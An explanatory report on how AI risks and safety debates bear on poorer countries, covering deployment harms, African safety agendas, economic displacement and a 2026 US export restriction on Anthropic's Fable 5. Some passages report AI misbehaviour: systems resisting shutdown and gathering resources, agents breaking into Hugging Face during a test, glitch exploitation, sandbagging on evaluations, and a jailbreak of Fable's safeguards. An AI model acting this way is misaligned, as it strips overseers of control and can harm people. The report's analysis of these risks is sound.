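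A lack of basic services is another obstacle. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack regular electricity, and about two-thirds lack a consistent internet connection. Nearly nine in ten of the region's 10-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. A government that asks for help with AI may therefore need power lines and reading lessons first, which would help even if AI turned out to be less useful than expected.

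Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, argues in the foreword that delay is the greater danger. Britain was about four times as rich per person as India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times as rich by the end of the 20th century. He thinks developing countries should let richer ones worry about whether AI might eventually destroy humanity. This is advice about where governments with few resources should direct their attention, and Gill doesn't estimate how likely such a disaster is. Ramaphosa's speech a month later showed that the president of at least one middle-income country did not intend to leave the subject to others.

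### Public concern

Citizens don't necessarily share their governments' enthusiasm for AI. The World Bank finds that attitudes vary widely between countries and don't neatly follow income. Many people in Latin America, where most countries are middle-income, share the worries of Americans and Europeans about white-collar jobs, energy use, biased algorithms and privacy. For Africa, the Bank describes the views of policymakers rather than the public. They are excited about better public services but anxious that AI will widen the digital divide. Differences between the two regions' reported views may therefore reflect who was described as much as where they live.

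Comparing teachers is fairer, since they do similar work everywhere. According to the Bank, teachers in higher-income countries are especially concerned about the risks of AI in education. They may have seen more pupils hand in work that a chatbot wrote. It may also be that a teacher with 60 pupils and few textbooks has more to gain from a free assistant. Either way, concern about AI in the classroom is a poor measure of concern about AI in general.

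Businesses are more optimistic. The Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, with the United States for comparison. About one in five small firms in the six developing economies already used AI chatbots, only slightly fewer than in the United States. Firms expect large productivity gains from AI and a positive effect on employment. But the survey covered only registered businesses with at least five workers, so it left out street traders and most family farms. An owner who expects to benefit from AI may also see its effect on jobs differently from an employee.

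None of these findings measures fear of losing control of AI. They can't be compared with the American poll in which a third of people saw a high risk of human extinction, because nobody asked the Kenyan firms or the Latin American teachers about that risk. An online poll would also leave out the 2.2 billion people who, by ITU's count, are offline.

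## Which harms does the superintelligence debate leave out?

Researchers in Africa and elsewhere argue that the debate about superintelligence overlooks much of the harm AI can do in poorer countries. They point to ordinary systems, such as a translation tool that mistranslates a diagnosis or welfare software whose decisions nobody can appeal. Most of them accept that very capable models could be dangerous. They object that safety bodies test for those dangers but rarely check what happens when a clinic or ministry with few resources uses a model. This description of safety bodies is largely right, but there is much less evidence for the further claim that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from other harms.

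### Model risk and deployment risk

Orembo (2026) makes the complaint most clearly, in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

Orembo separates model risk from deployment risk. Her model risks include deception, autonomous action, hacking and help with biological weapons. Her deployment risks include discrimination, exclusion, surveillance, language failures and decisions that people can't challenge. A tester can look for model risks with little more than the model, but deployment risks also depend on who uses the model, whom they use it on, and what those people can do when it goes wrong.

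Orembo calls the worries about frontier models legitimate, but thinks they have taken over the meaning of "safety". The safety session at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July was about making national rules compatible, which assumed that governments already agreed on their purpose. A delegate from Pakistan objected that a small group of countries and companies writes the standards. Costa Rica's science minister pointed out that when a few places have most of the AI infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about AI's risks.

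Orembo also argues that safety rules rely on institutions that the rules don't create. She lists working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and internet access, formal jobs that leave records, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. A company's transparency report achieves little unless a journalist reads it, a regulator asks questions about it or a lawyer uses it in court.

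One of her examples is an automated welfare system that offers no way to appeal. She doesn't describe a real case, but suppose a ministry pays a monthly grant to a million poor households and buys software to find those that no longer qualify. The software wrongly flags 20,000 households, or 2% of the total. One belongs to a bricklayer with no regular employer. His relatives sent money to his phone to pay for a funeral, the software counted it as income, and the grant stopped.

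In a country with the institutions on Orembo's list, the family would get a letter with a reason and a deadline for appeal. The bricklayer could show evidence of his earnings to an official who could restore the grant. If enough families complained, a reporter or a judge would notice the pattern. Without those institutions, the family finds out when the money doesn't arrive. The clerk at the district office can't overrule the software, the bricklayer has no payslips, and going to court would cost more than the grant is worth. If hardly anyone manages to complain, the ministry will record the 20,000 decisions as correct and the unpaid grants as a saving.

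Testing whether the software can deceive people or design weapons would reveal none of this. More accurate software would help only partly, since halving the error rate would still leave 10,000 families without a remedy. The ministry could protect many more families by continuing each payment until an official had reviewed the case, but it would then also pay some people who no longer qualified.

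Rich countries make similar mistakes. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme automatically averaged people's incomes and used the results to demand money back from welfare recipients. It ran for about three years before a court case in 2019 led the government to concede that such a debt was unlawful. The remedy was slow even there, but recipients had lawyers and a court to turn to, which a promise of safeguards in a policy document cannot replace. Iluobe and Selvan warn that the safety language in African AI strategies probably goes beyond what the countries' institutions can carry out.

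### Medical errors in under-served languages

The United Nations panel gives an example from Tigrinya, which has seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A nurse would probably notice the last error. The other two may be more dangerous because syphilis and diabetes are believable diagnoses, so a patient could get the wrong treatment.

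These examples show that serious errors occur, but the panel doesn't say how often or whether they have hurt any patients. The errors are partly due to the model's limited abilities, since a better model would translate Tigrinya better. But the panel cites recent studies in which the gap between dominant and under-represented languages was not narrowing, so general progress in AI may not solve the problem. By one estimate, over 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations that developers would need to include them properly. For those languages, the main obstacle may be that nobody has paid for the work.

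The panel concludes that AI systems aren't ready for high-stakes use until someone has adapted, restricted and tested them for the language and culture concerned. It also says that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, not just the model. This is close to Orembo's position, and it comes from a group that takes loss of control seriously. Careful local work can succeed, as in Rwanda, where health workers responded well to a clinical AI application that translated to and from Kinyarwanda.

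According to the panel, the Global South is more exposed to harm from AI in general because its countries rely on foreign software, have less capacity to limit and repair damage, and appear less in the data, which makes AI perform worse there. The panel also reports an estimate that people have turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South into sexualised deepfakes. It gives no matching figure for rich countries, so we can't tell from this estimate how unequal the problem is.

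### An African list of risks

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, set out a broader list of dangers. They sort them into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks, the same three groups that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report used.

The harms from malicious use include surveillance, election interference and fraud. Ugandan police say facial recognition helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists worry about police use of it because the government has a poor human rights record. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments aimed at influencing Ghana's presidential election. Ghanaian fraudsters have used deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives in mobile money scams.

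Malfunctions include errors that affect some groups far more than others. In one study of facial recognition software, the error rate was 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women. Companies built those systems outside Africa, but an African police force or bank that bought one would get the same errors.

Systemic risks come from AI's wider effects on society. India and sub-Saharan Africa will supply about two-thirds of the world's new workers in the coming years, and entry-level jobs appear to be the most vulnerable to AI. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), an account of a discussion that included Segun, adds that automation may close off outsourced digital work as a route to development. It also asks whose water will cool data centres in places already short of it.

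Some of the evidence is less relevant to AI than it first appears. Segun and colleagues mention the rumours that led people to attack health workers during Ebola outbreaks in 2018 and 2020, before convincing AI-written text was widely available. They also mention the Nigerian government's attempt to gain the power to delete Twitter posts, which didn't require AI. These cases are better evidence of weaknesses that AI could make worse than of harm it has already done.

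The list also mentions "loss of control", but its examples concern armed groups that might seize AI-enabled weapons. In the superintelligence debate, the phrase refers to the possibility that nobody could control the system. Counting mentions of the phrase would therefore overestimate how much the two discussions have in common.

### Vulnerability and the word "existential"

Writers on superintelligence usually reserve the term "existential risk" for dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Singh and Vale challenge this usage in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay published by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. They argue that whether a hazard threatens people's existence depends on their vulnerability and exposure to it, as well as on the hazard itself.

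In their economic example, Singh and Vale imagine companies in rich countries replacing their call-centre staff in Manila and Manchester with the same chatbot. A worker with savings and unemployment benefit has time to look for another job, but one with neither may soon be unable to buy food. The same hazard therefore threatens only the second worker's survival. Singh and Vale make similar arguments about autonomous weapons, which they say rich countries mostly use against people in poorer ones, and about the electronic waste that poorer countries receive from richer ones.

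Singh and Vale conclude that these present and near-term dangers match the predicted dangers of superintelligence in magnitude and moral significance. The argument about vulnerability shows why losing a job can be deadly in one place and merely unpleasant in another, but it doesn't establish that conclusion. The closure of every call centre in the Philippines would still be a much smaller event than human extinction. Singh and Vale also don't estimate how many people the harms they describe would affect.

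Orembo also uses "existential" for slow harms, such as exclusion from credit. Using the same word for a threat to a family's survival and a threat to the human species makes the two harder to compare. It is also unnecessary when arguing for action on present harms, since a government can reasonably put a common, preventable harm ahead of a larger one that it doesn't know how to prevent.

### Measuring a catastrophe in a small economy

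Mostly African researchers have tried to apply ideas about vulnerability to testing frontier models. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) define a severe AI risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause losses equal to 5% of a country's GDP. They also count a risk as severe if it could kill or gravely injure hundreds of people within weeks.

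They explain how such a risk emerges using the same three elements as Singh and Vale. A hazard is the source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets it do harm, and exposure is where the two meet. They compare this to malaria. In the 1950s the World Health Organization began a global campaign to eradicate the disease, using much the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where public health systems were weak and malaria was widespread. The hazard was the same across regions, but vulnerability and exposure differed.

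Some of the examples Ireri and colleagues give bear directly on containment. If an AI agent runs in the cloud and its human supervisor loses the internet connection, the supervisor can't stop it. A power cut could also disable the equipment meant to contain a system or warn people about it, and only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. Ireri and colleagues therefore recommend designs that fail safely without constant human supervision. Developers may be wrong to assume such supervision in many of the places where people will use their products.

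Two further conditions narrow the definition. The first is amplification, meaning that AI must make an existing danger much greater. Ireri and colleagues apply a "but-for" test, so a disaster counts only if it would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. An ethnic massacre would count if AI-written incitement made it possible, but not if the killers would have acted on the same scale anyway. The second condition is suddenness, so a thousand deaths spread over a decade would not qualify. They exclude slow harms because they think these require different methods of study.

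The suddenness condition excludes many of the harms that Orembo describes. A welfare system that deprives families of food over several years would probably not count as sudden, nor would prescriptions mistranslated a few at a time over a long period. An evaluation can therefore focus on Africa and still miss common deployment risks.

Ireri and colleagues also object to fixed sums of money as thresholds for catastrophe. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets lower thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Financial losses of these sizes would be far more serious for some economies than for others.

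| Country | Annual output | $1 billion as a share of output | $200 billion as a share of output | 5% of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | 122% | 24,300% | $41 million |
| Kenya | $130 billion | 0.8% | 154% | $6.5 billion |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | 0.03% | 5.6% | $180 billion |

A disaster could cause damage equal to a year of São Tomé and Príncipe's output and still not reach California's financial threshold. Reaching OpenAI's threshold would take about $200 billion in damage, or about 243 years of the country's output. For Kenya, a $200 billion loss would be more than a year and a half of output and 20 times its foreign reserves. Ireri and colleagues think Britain could recover from a loss of that size by using its reserves, borrowing and claiming on insurance.

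The 5% rule sets a lower threshold than OpenAI's for economies smaller than $4 trillion, which includes nearly all countries. It sets a lower threshold than California's law only for economies under $20 billion. In Kenya, 5% of output is $6.5 billion, so the rule would be more lenient than the law. The rule also works badly for very large economies. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year, so a $1 trillion disaster there would not count as severe. Evaluators could avoid both problems by using either the fixed threshold or 5% of output, whichever is lower.

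The same objection applies to the fixed number of deaths, which Ireri and colleagues keep. Two thousand deaths would be nearly 1% of the population of São Tomé and Príncipe. A good reason not to adjust the number, however, is that a life is worth the same in a large country as in a small one. A fixed sum of money, by contrast, gives the most weight to places with expensive property.

### Does one danger crowd out the other?

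Singh and Vale say that visions of an AI apocalypse distract from present harms. They think superintelligence gets attention partly because it is dramatic, easy to picture and flattering to human ingenuity. This explanation could apply to the public, institutions or both.

The evidence on individual people goes against the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which people exposed to stories about existential risk reported more worry about catastrophes but no less worry about current harms. The review notes that this leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' time, which are more limited than a person's capacity for concern.

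*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim about institutions into steps. One version holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which draws attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the fear. More investment also doesn't necessarily reduce attention to harm, because companies worry about immediate failures that damage their brands. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves could distract from current harms, but this criticism of lobbying would apply whether or not they mentioned superintelligence.

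Some institutional decisions fit the argument that the superintelligence debate distracts from other harms, such as the British institute dropping bias from its work and the EU delaying its rules on high-risk uses of AI. But neither decision proves that concern about superintelligence displaced work on other harms. Other British government programmes remained responsible for bias, and the EU's timetable doesn't show whether concern about frontier models contributed to the delay.

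Research on AI safety has similar gaps. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the AI safety literature contains no attempts to address anti-Blackness, while AI safety has come to dominate AI politics and institutions. If that finding holds up, it is strong evidence of an omission. Showing that AI safety has displaced work on racial harm would also require evidence that money or researchers moved from that work to frontier risks, or that new funds would otherwise have gone to it.

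*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does could make other threats to humanity worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust official information would find it harder to respond to a pandemic. The paper presents its analysis as a first step and doesn't estimate how likely any of these routes to disaster is.

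Supporters of work on advanced AI can also reply that a catastrophe would harm even countries that had concentrated on other problems. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) expect the effects of risks from advanced AI to be disproportionately severe in Africa. Singh and Vale's argument about vulnerability supports this view, since a disaster does more damage where hospitals and public finances are already weak. Many of the people who want more attention to African harms also work on frontier risks. Abungu and Wiaterek, for example, helped write *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, and Abungu and Okolo are among Ireri's co-authors.

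The two concerns require some of the same testing. Ireri and colleagues looked for forms of misalignment unique to Africa and found none. Developers everywhere use similar training methods and model designs, so a model that learns to exploit a badly chosen goal will do so in any country. But unfamiliar languages and conditions can expose faults that never appeared in the original tests. Testing models in Tigrinya, for example, might reveal both dangerous translations and safeguards that stop working, and these findings would also interest developers in California.

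Such a laboratory could build on Inspect, free software for running evaluations that Britain's institute publishes, and adapt it to other languages and to places with poor connections. At the lowest price Ireri and colleagues quote for a leading commercial model, 50 million tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) would cost $500. They say such a project could cost $6,000 a month, which is 12 times as much. Testing several models in several languages could account for the difference. Running the largest open-weight models would require equipment costing $40,000 to $300,000 or more.

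Work on the two kinds of harm could share software more easily than staff. A Tigrinya-speaking nurse can judge a medical translation but probably can't tell whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. Neither skill would restore the bricklayer's grant, because he needs an official who can overrule the software. A government that hired another model tester instead of that official would be putting the risks of superintelligence ahead of harms like his.

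## Why might superintelligence matter to countries that will not build it?

Very capable AI could harm people in countries that have no part in building it. It could undercut their exports, arm their militias or help their rulers stay in power. Most such harms don't require superintelligence. The main exception is a disaster involving a system that nobody can control, which is also the danger a poor country can do least about on its own.

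Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the fullest version of this case in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Cecil Abungu coordinates ILINA, an AI safety research programme in Kenya. The paper defines "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision, which is closer to artificial general intelligence than to superintelligence. In 2024 Abungu and his colleagues expected such systems within five to ten years. They describe six ways these systems could cause harm, and argue that weaknesses many poorer countries already have would make each one worse.

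### Losing the advantage of cheap labour

Many poorer countries earn foreign currency by selling goods and services that take a lot of labour, because their wages are low. Abungu and colleagues think AI could remove this advantage. Software would first replace the online work, such as customer service and IT support, that foreign companies send to these countries to save money. If AI also made robots good enough for factories, foreign companies could bring manufacturing home too. Countries with few other exports would have little to replace the lost income, and most of the gains would go to rich countries and China.

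The evidence that AI threatens jobs is stronger for online work than for factory work. Even Indermit Gill of the World Bank, who wants poorer countries to adopt AI quickly, warns that it threatens call centres and entry-level jobs in software, finance and business services. The Bank's estimate of the jobs that generative AI puts at risk in poorer countries is low, which is evidence against mass unemployment, but it doesn't cover robots. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* describes research on 135 countries which found that developing economies may see disruption before productivity gains. People in jobs that AI could automate are often online already, while poor digital infrastructure delays the benefits for others.

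Low wages give factory and farm workers some protection from being replaced by robots. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the American grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where that worker costs $65,000, the employer would save $15,000 a year. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take about 14 years to fall to the Malawian wage. Until then, Malawian workers could also undercut the robot in export markets, unless it worked much faster than they did.

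### Can imported machines replace lost exports?

The Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff argues that countries without AI profits to tax cannot use them to support workers who lose their jobs. Suppose a call centre in Manila pays 1,000 people $5,000 a year each, and its American client replaces it with software costing $1 million a year. The Philippines loses $5 million in wages and the taxes on them. The client saves at least $4 million and the software company earns $1 million, but both companies are in the United States, so the Philippine government has less tax revenue to support more people out of work. Foreign aid is unlikely to make up the difference. *We may miss the sweatshops*, in The Argument, points out that there is little precedent for large, sustained transfers from rich countries to poor ones.

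Karthik Tadepalli, a development economist who moved into AI safety, agrees in *Six takes on AI and global development* (2026) that exporting services such as call centres and back-office legal work is "dead" as a way to grow. He thinks people overrated it anyway. It worked for India and, to a lesser extent, the Philippines, but other countries might not have been able to copy them. He also doubts that services sold within a country, such as transport and shops, could replace it, because they need manufactured goods to carry and sell.

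He is more hopeful about importing machines with built-in AI, such as self-driving tractors, crop-spraying drones and warehouse robots. Educating a workforce takes decades, whereas a ship can deliver a tractor in weeks. If a Filipino company bought drones and harvested more rice, some of the extra income would stay in the Philippines even though foreigners had designed the drones.

Rogoff and Tadepalli disagree about whether a country needs its own AI companies to tax AI profits. Who is right depends partly on what the machines cost. A manufacturer with no competitors could charge nearly as much as the extra rice was worth, and most of the profit would go abroad, as Rogoff fears. If many manufacturers competed, Filipino farmers and companies would keep more of the profit.

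Rogoff worries that governments will lack the money to help displaced workers, while Tadepalli worries that they may have the money but not want to spend it. Tadepalli fears an "intelligence curse", in which rulers stop investing in people because the economy no longer needs their labour. A government that gets its revenue from automated farms, for example, has less reason to run good schools.

The loss of exports that Tadepalli predicts would also make his hopes for machines harder to fulfil. He takes the idea from a model in Proenca's *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026). Proenca notes that exports earn the dollars that pay for foreign equipment, put local firms in contact with demanding customers, and give them a market bigger than their own country. A country that lost its exports would lose these benefits just when it needed to buy machines. It could borrow,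 but both writers expect investment in AI to push up interest rates, and Tadepalli thinks this could drive some heavily indebted countries into default. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) also finds that public debt leaves many governments little room for expensive AI policies. Governments could instead hold down the interest paid to savers so that firms can borrow cheaply, as some did in East Asia, but ordinary savers would bear much of the cost.

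Buying the machines may not be enough, either. Imam and Temple (2026) argue in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* that catching up depends less on access to AI than on the capacity to use new knowledge productively, since a technology can spread widely without closing the productivity gap. A tractor can arrive in weeks, but the roads, mechanics and managers needed to make it profitable take much longer to develop. The Lilongwe example suggests that machines will be profitable first where they do something workers can't, rather than where they replace someone earning $2,000 a year.

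Economic models differ on how AI would affect the gap between rich and poor countries, mainly because they use different assumptions about whose work it replaces. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* assumes that "robots" replace labour of all kinds, and finds that the gap widens. *What will AI do to global inequality* assumes that AI replaces only skilled workers, who are more common in rich countries. Wages in rich and poor countries then converge, but incomes still diverge because rich countries own most of the AI. To stop the gap from growing, poorer countries would need to receive around two-thirds of the world's AI profits, but they now own a low single-digit percentage of AI capital. In this model, poorer countries fall further behind but don't become poorer in absolute terms.

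More capable AI might suit poorer countries better than today's assistants do. Björkegren (2026), in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, notes that fewer than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, compared with 41% in high-income countries. A tool that helps managers work faster is of little use to a business that has none. A system that could plan a whole marketing campaign might help the owner of such a business much more, though someone would still have to notice the system's mistakes.

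In Coefficient Giving's central scenario, AI automates nearly all work in the leading economies over 15 years, their growth reaches 18% a year, and developing countries adopt AI in production ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the developing countries is about a fifth of what it would have been if they had adopted AI immediately, though they could still be richer than they are today. The result depends on robots that can do most physical work, and Proenca himself quotes two economists, Moll and Imas, who consider double-digit growth "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years.

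### Armed conflict and lasting authoritarian rule

Autonomous weapons let leaders fight while risking fewer of their own soldiers, which could make wars politically easier to start. They also give small groups abilities that used to require a trained army. Abungu and colleagues expect more capable AI to increase both dangers, for example by coordinating swarms of drones or helping people without scientific training make biological weapons. Africa, Asia and the Middle East already have the most armed conflicts. In 2017, Africa alone had more than 50 that did not involve a government.

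Abungu and colleagues argue that armed groups in poor countries could get such weapons even if they can't build or afford them now. Foreign governments supply factions they favour, smugglers move drones across borders, fighters adapt commercial products, and prices fall. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates all face accusations of supplying drones and other weapons to the warring sides in Sudan. There is good evidence that armies already use AI and that drones reach poor countries. There is much less evidence that AI makes wars more frequent, and for that claim the paper relies mostly on experts' reasoning about what could happen.

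AI could also help authoritarian rulers last longer. A dictator needs people to watch his opponents and soldiers willing to shoot them, and he loses power if enough of those watchers and soldiers stop obeying. AI agents could monitor messages and block criticism continuously, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Abungu and colleagues think many poorer countries would struggle to prevent this because they have weak data protection, underfunded civil society groups and courts vulnerable to corruption.

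The paper cites reports that governments already use AI to monitor journalists, politicians and activists in countries including Uganda and Zimbabwe. It also claims that a history of repression makes it "infinitely likely" that later rulers will feel emboldened to do the same, but its own examples don't support this. In 1977 all but four Latin American countries were under dictatorship, and many of them later became democracies. AI might make such changes harder, but this history can't show how much harder.

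### Manipulation and culture

An AI assistant that knows a user's worries, habits and finances could tailor its arguments to them, and a natural voice could make it seem like a friend. Abungu and colleagues think people in poorer countries are especially vulnerable to this because they trust technology more and have had less education. In one survey, people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did.

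Trusting AI doesn't show that someone is easy to manipulate, though, and the paper's definition of the Global South excludes China. The evidence on education comes from studies of misinformation, including one in which people with less education were more likely to believe false scientific claims. That may not apply to persuasion by chatbots. People in low-income countries also use chatbots much less, which limits their direct exposure for now. Manipulation is one of the weaker arguments for a risk to poorer countries in particular, although scammers who use AI can reach people by phone even if they never use a chatbot.

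The cultural argument starts from firmer evidence. Language models learn from internet text that represents some societies far more than others, and the people who rate their answers bring their own cultural assumptions. One study found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo expressed much more secular values than GPT-3, and attributed the change to training on human feedback. A clerk or teacher who relied on such a model for every letter and lesson might gradually spread its assumptions. Abungu and colleagues fear this would further subordinate cultures that American television and other technologies have already pushed aside.

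Abungu and colleagues doubt that local developers could solve the problem by retraining a foreign model on local data, because its basic values would be hard to change. This seems too pessimistic for open-weight models, since the original developers can't stop users from removing even deliberate safeguards. According to the World Bank, regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia already build on open models. Abungu and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a language can survive while its speakers' culture remains subordinate. For example, a chatbot could speak perfect Yoruba but give advice about marriage that reflects Californian values.

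### Systems that pursue the wrong aims

The last route is most closely connected to containment. Training could leave a capable system with a harmful aim, and the system might then resist shutdown and acquire resources because both would help it achieve almost any aim. Abungu and colleagues think this could lead to mass death and possibly human extinction.

Weak hospitals and public finances would make some of these disasters worse. But extinction would kill everyone, rich or poor, so Abungu and colleagues make an argument about justice instead. They consider it particularly unfair for people to die because of a technology that others built and mainly benefited from. They also point out that many communities in the Global South place great value on caring for future generations.

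Writing in 2024, they had only modest evidence of misbehaviour, such as an AI that won a game by exploiting glitches. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face while working on a test assignment. That makes the mechanism much harder to dismiss, though a catastrophe would still require far greater abilities.

A dictator can use AI to stay in power only if it keeps obeying him, so the worst form of AI-backed authoritarian rule is incompatible with a complete loss of control over AI. Better methods of control would reduce the danger of a runaway system, but they could also give the dictator more dependable AI for policing. Poorer countries therefore have reason to care about who controls AI as well as whether anyone does.

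### Which harms need superintelligence?

| Route | Cheaper or wider use of existing AI | AI that matches people at most work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | Call centres and back offices lose work | Robots compete with factory and farm workers | Not needed |
| Armed conflict | More groups use drones and automated targeting | Small groups run large attacks | Could invent weapons nobody can defend against |
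| Authoritarian rule | Surveillance and censorship cost less | Rulers need fewer police, soldiers and workers | Could make a regime almost impossible to remove |
| Manipulation | Scams and propaganda increase | Personal assistants influence daily decisions | Could persuade people in ways they can't detect |
| Cultural subordination | Chatbots repeat the biases in their training | The same biases spread through schools and offices | Not needed |
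| Misaligned systems | Agents damage computers or steal data | Disasters become larger and harder to stop | Could permanently escape human control |

A ban on superintelligence would therefore leave most of these harms in place. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job to an existing model once it became cheap enough. Abungu and colleagues accept that current AI could pose some version of every risk they describe, but argue that more capable systems would make them all much worse. Their argument gives poorer countries a good reason to follow the progress of advanced AI, but of these risks, only permanent loss of control depends mainly on superintelligence.

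### Is safety a luxury for poor governments?

Some people see AI safety as what economists call a luxury good, something people spend a larger share of their income on as they get richer. A government that can't supply enough medicine or electricity has good reason to put off dealing with uncertain or distant risks. Gill uses the same reasoning to advise leaving worries about human extinction to the rich world.

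Iluobe and Selvan, whose study of African policy found little discussion of loss of control, think this argument has some merit but reply that the most important AI risks for African countries are near-term. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already present, and dependence on foreign technology is growing. A government that waits until it is richer may by then have signed contracts and adopted standards that limit its choices.

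This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a poor government should ignore AI safety altogether. But it gives such a government little reason to work on loss of control, which isn't on the list of risks already present. Gill could accept that Kenya should protect its elections from deepfakes now and still say that Kenya should leave superintelligence to the United States and China.

They also reply that the trade-off between safety and development isn't fixed. They cite research showing that large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize, and argue that optimistic talk about AI encourages governments to see safety as an obstacle. Ministers who hear about AI mainly from people selling it may well underestimate its risks.

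But a priority's origin doesn't show that it is wrong. A ministry could adopt a company's view of AI and still be right to spend its next million dollars on nurses. The other side also has foreign backing. Canadian and British development funds paid for *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, and a Canadian think tank published Abungu and colleagues' paper. This backing doesn't discredit either work, but pointing to foreign influence can't settle how much attention loss of control deserves.

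Preventing loss of control also differs from a luxury because a country that spends nothing on it would still suffer the consequences if control were lost. But Malawi could spend its entire science budget on alignment research and barely change what American and Chinese companies build. Iluobe and Selvan themselves say that national governments can't manage such risks alone. The case for spending money on these risks therefore depends on whether poorer countries can influence those building superintelligence. Abungu, Malonza and Adan had already examined this question in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023).

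Abungu and colleagues recommend that governments appoint experts to study highly capable AI specifically, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments to consider its effects on poorer countries. These steps are fairly cheap. A study group would cost a few salaries, which a government could pay without cutting health services. Finding the experts may be harder, because a small country's few AI specialists are also needed to check its hospital and welfare software.

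## What would slowing or restricting AI cost poorer countries?

A short slowdown in developing the most advanced AI would probably do poorer countries little harm, because the tools they already use would keep working. Rules about who may use a model or buy a chip could harm them more and might not make them any safer. In June 2026 the United States imposed such a rule at a few hours' notice.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

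Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company as saying that the US government had helped to test Fable and approved its release.

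Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Its other models kept working.

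Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said the letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

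An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Its use also had a weak basis in earlier practice, since the department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

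The government relaxed the order on 26 June, letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic said in exchange that it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Mythos remained available only to selected American organisations, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. A bank in Nairobi could therefore use Fable again, but not Mythos, the model best suited to finding weaknesses in the bank's computers.

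A software developer in Cape Town described the loss in a blog post, *America Switched Off My AI* (2026). The developer had used Fable to trace faulty currency figures through a company's purchasing data. The developer had also built a system that could switch between AI suppliers, but none of the other models was as good. The developer accepted that governments have to think about security, but objected to paying the same price as an American for access that depended on a passport.

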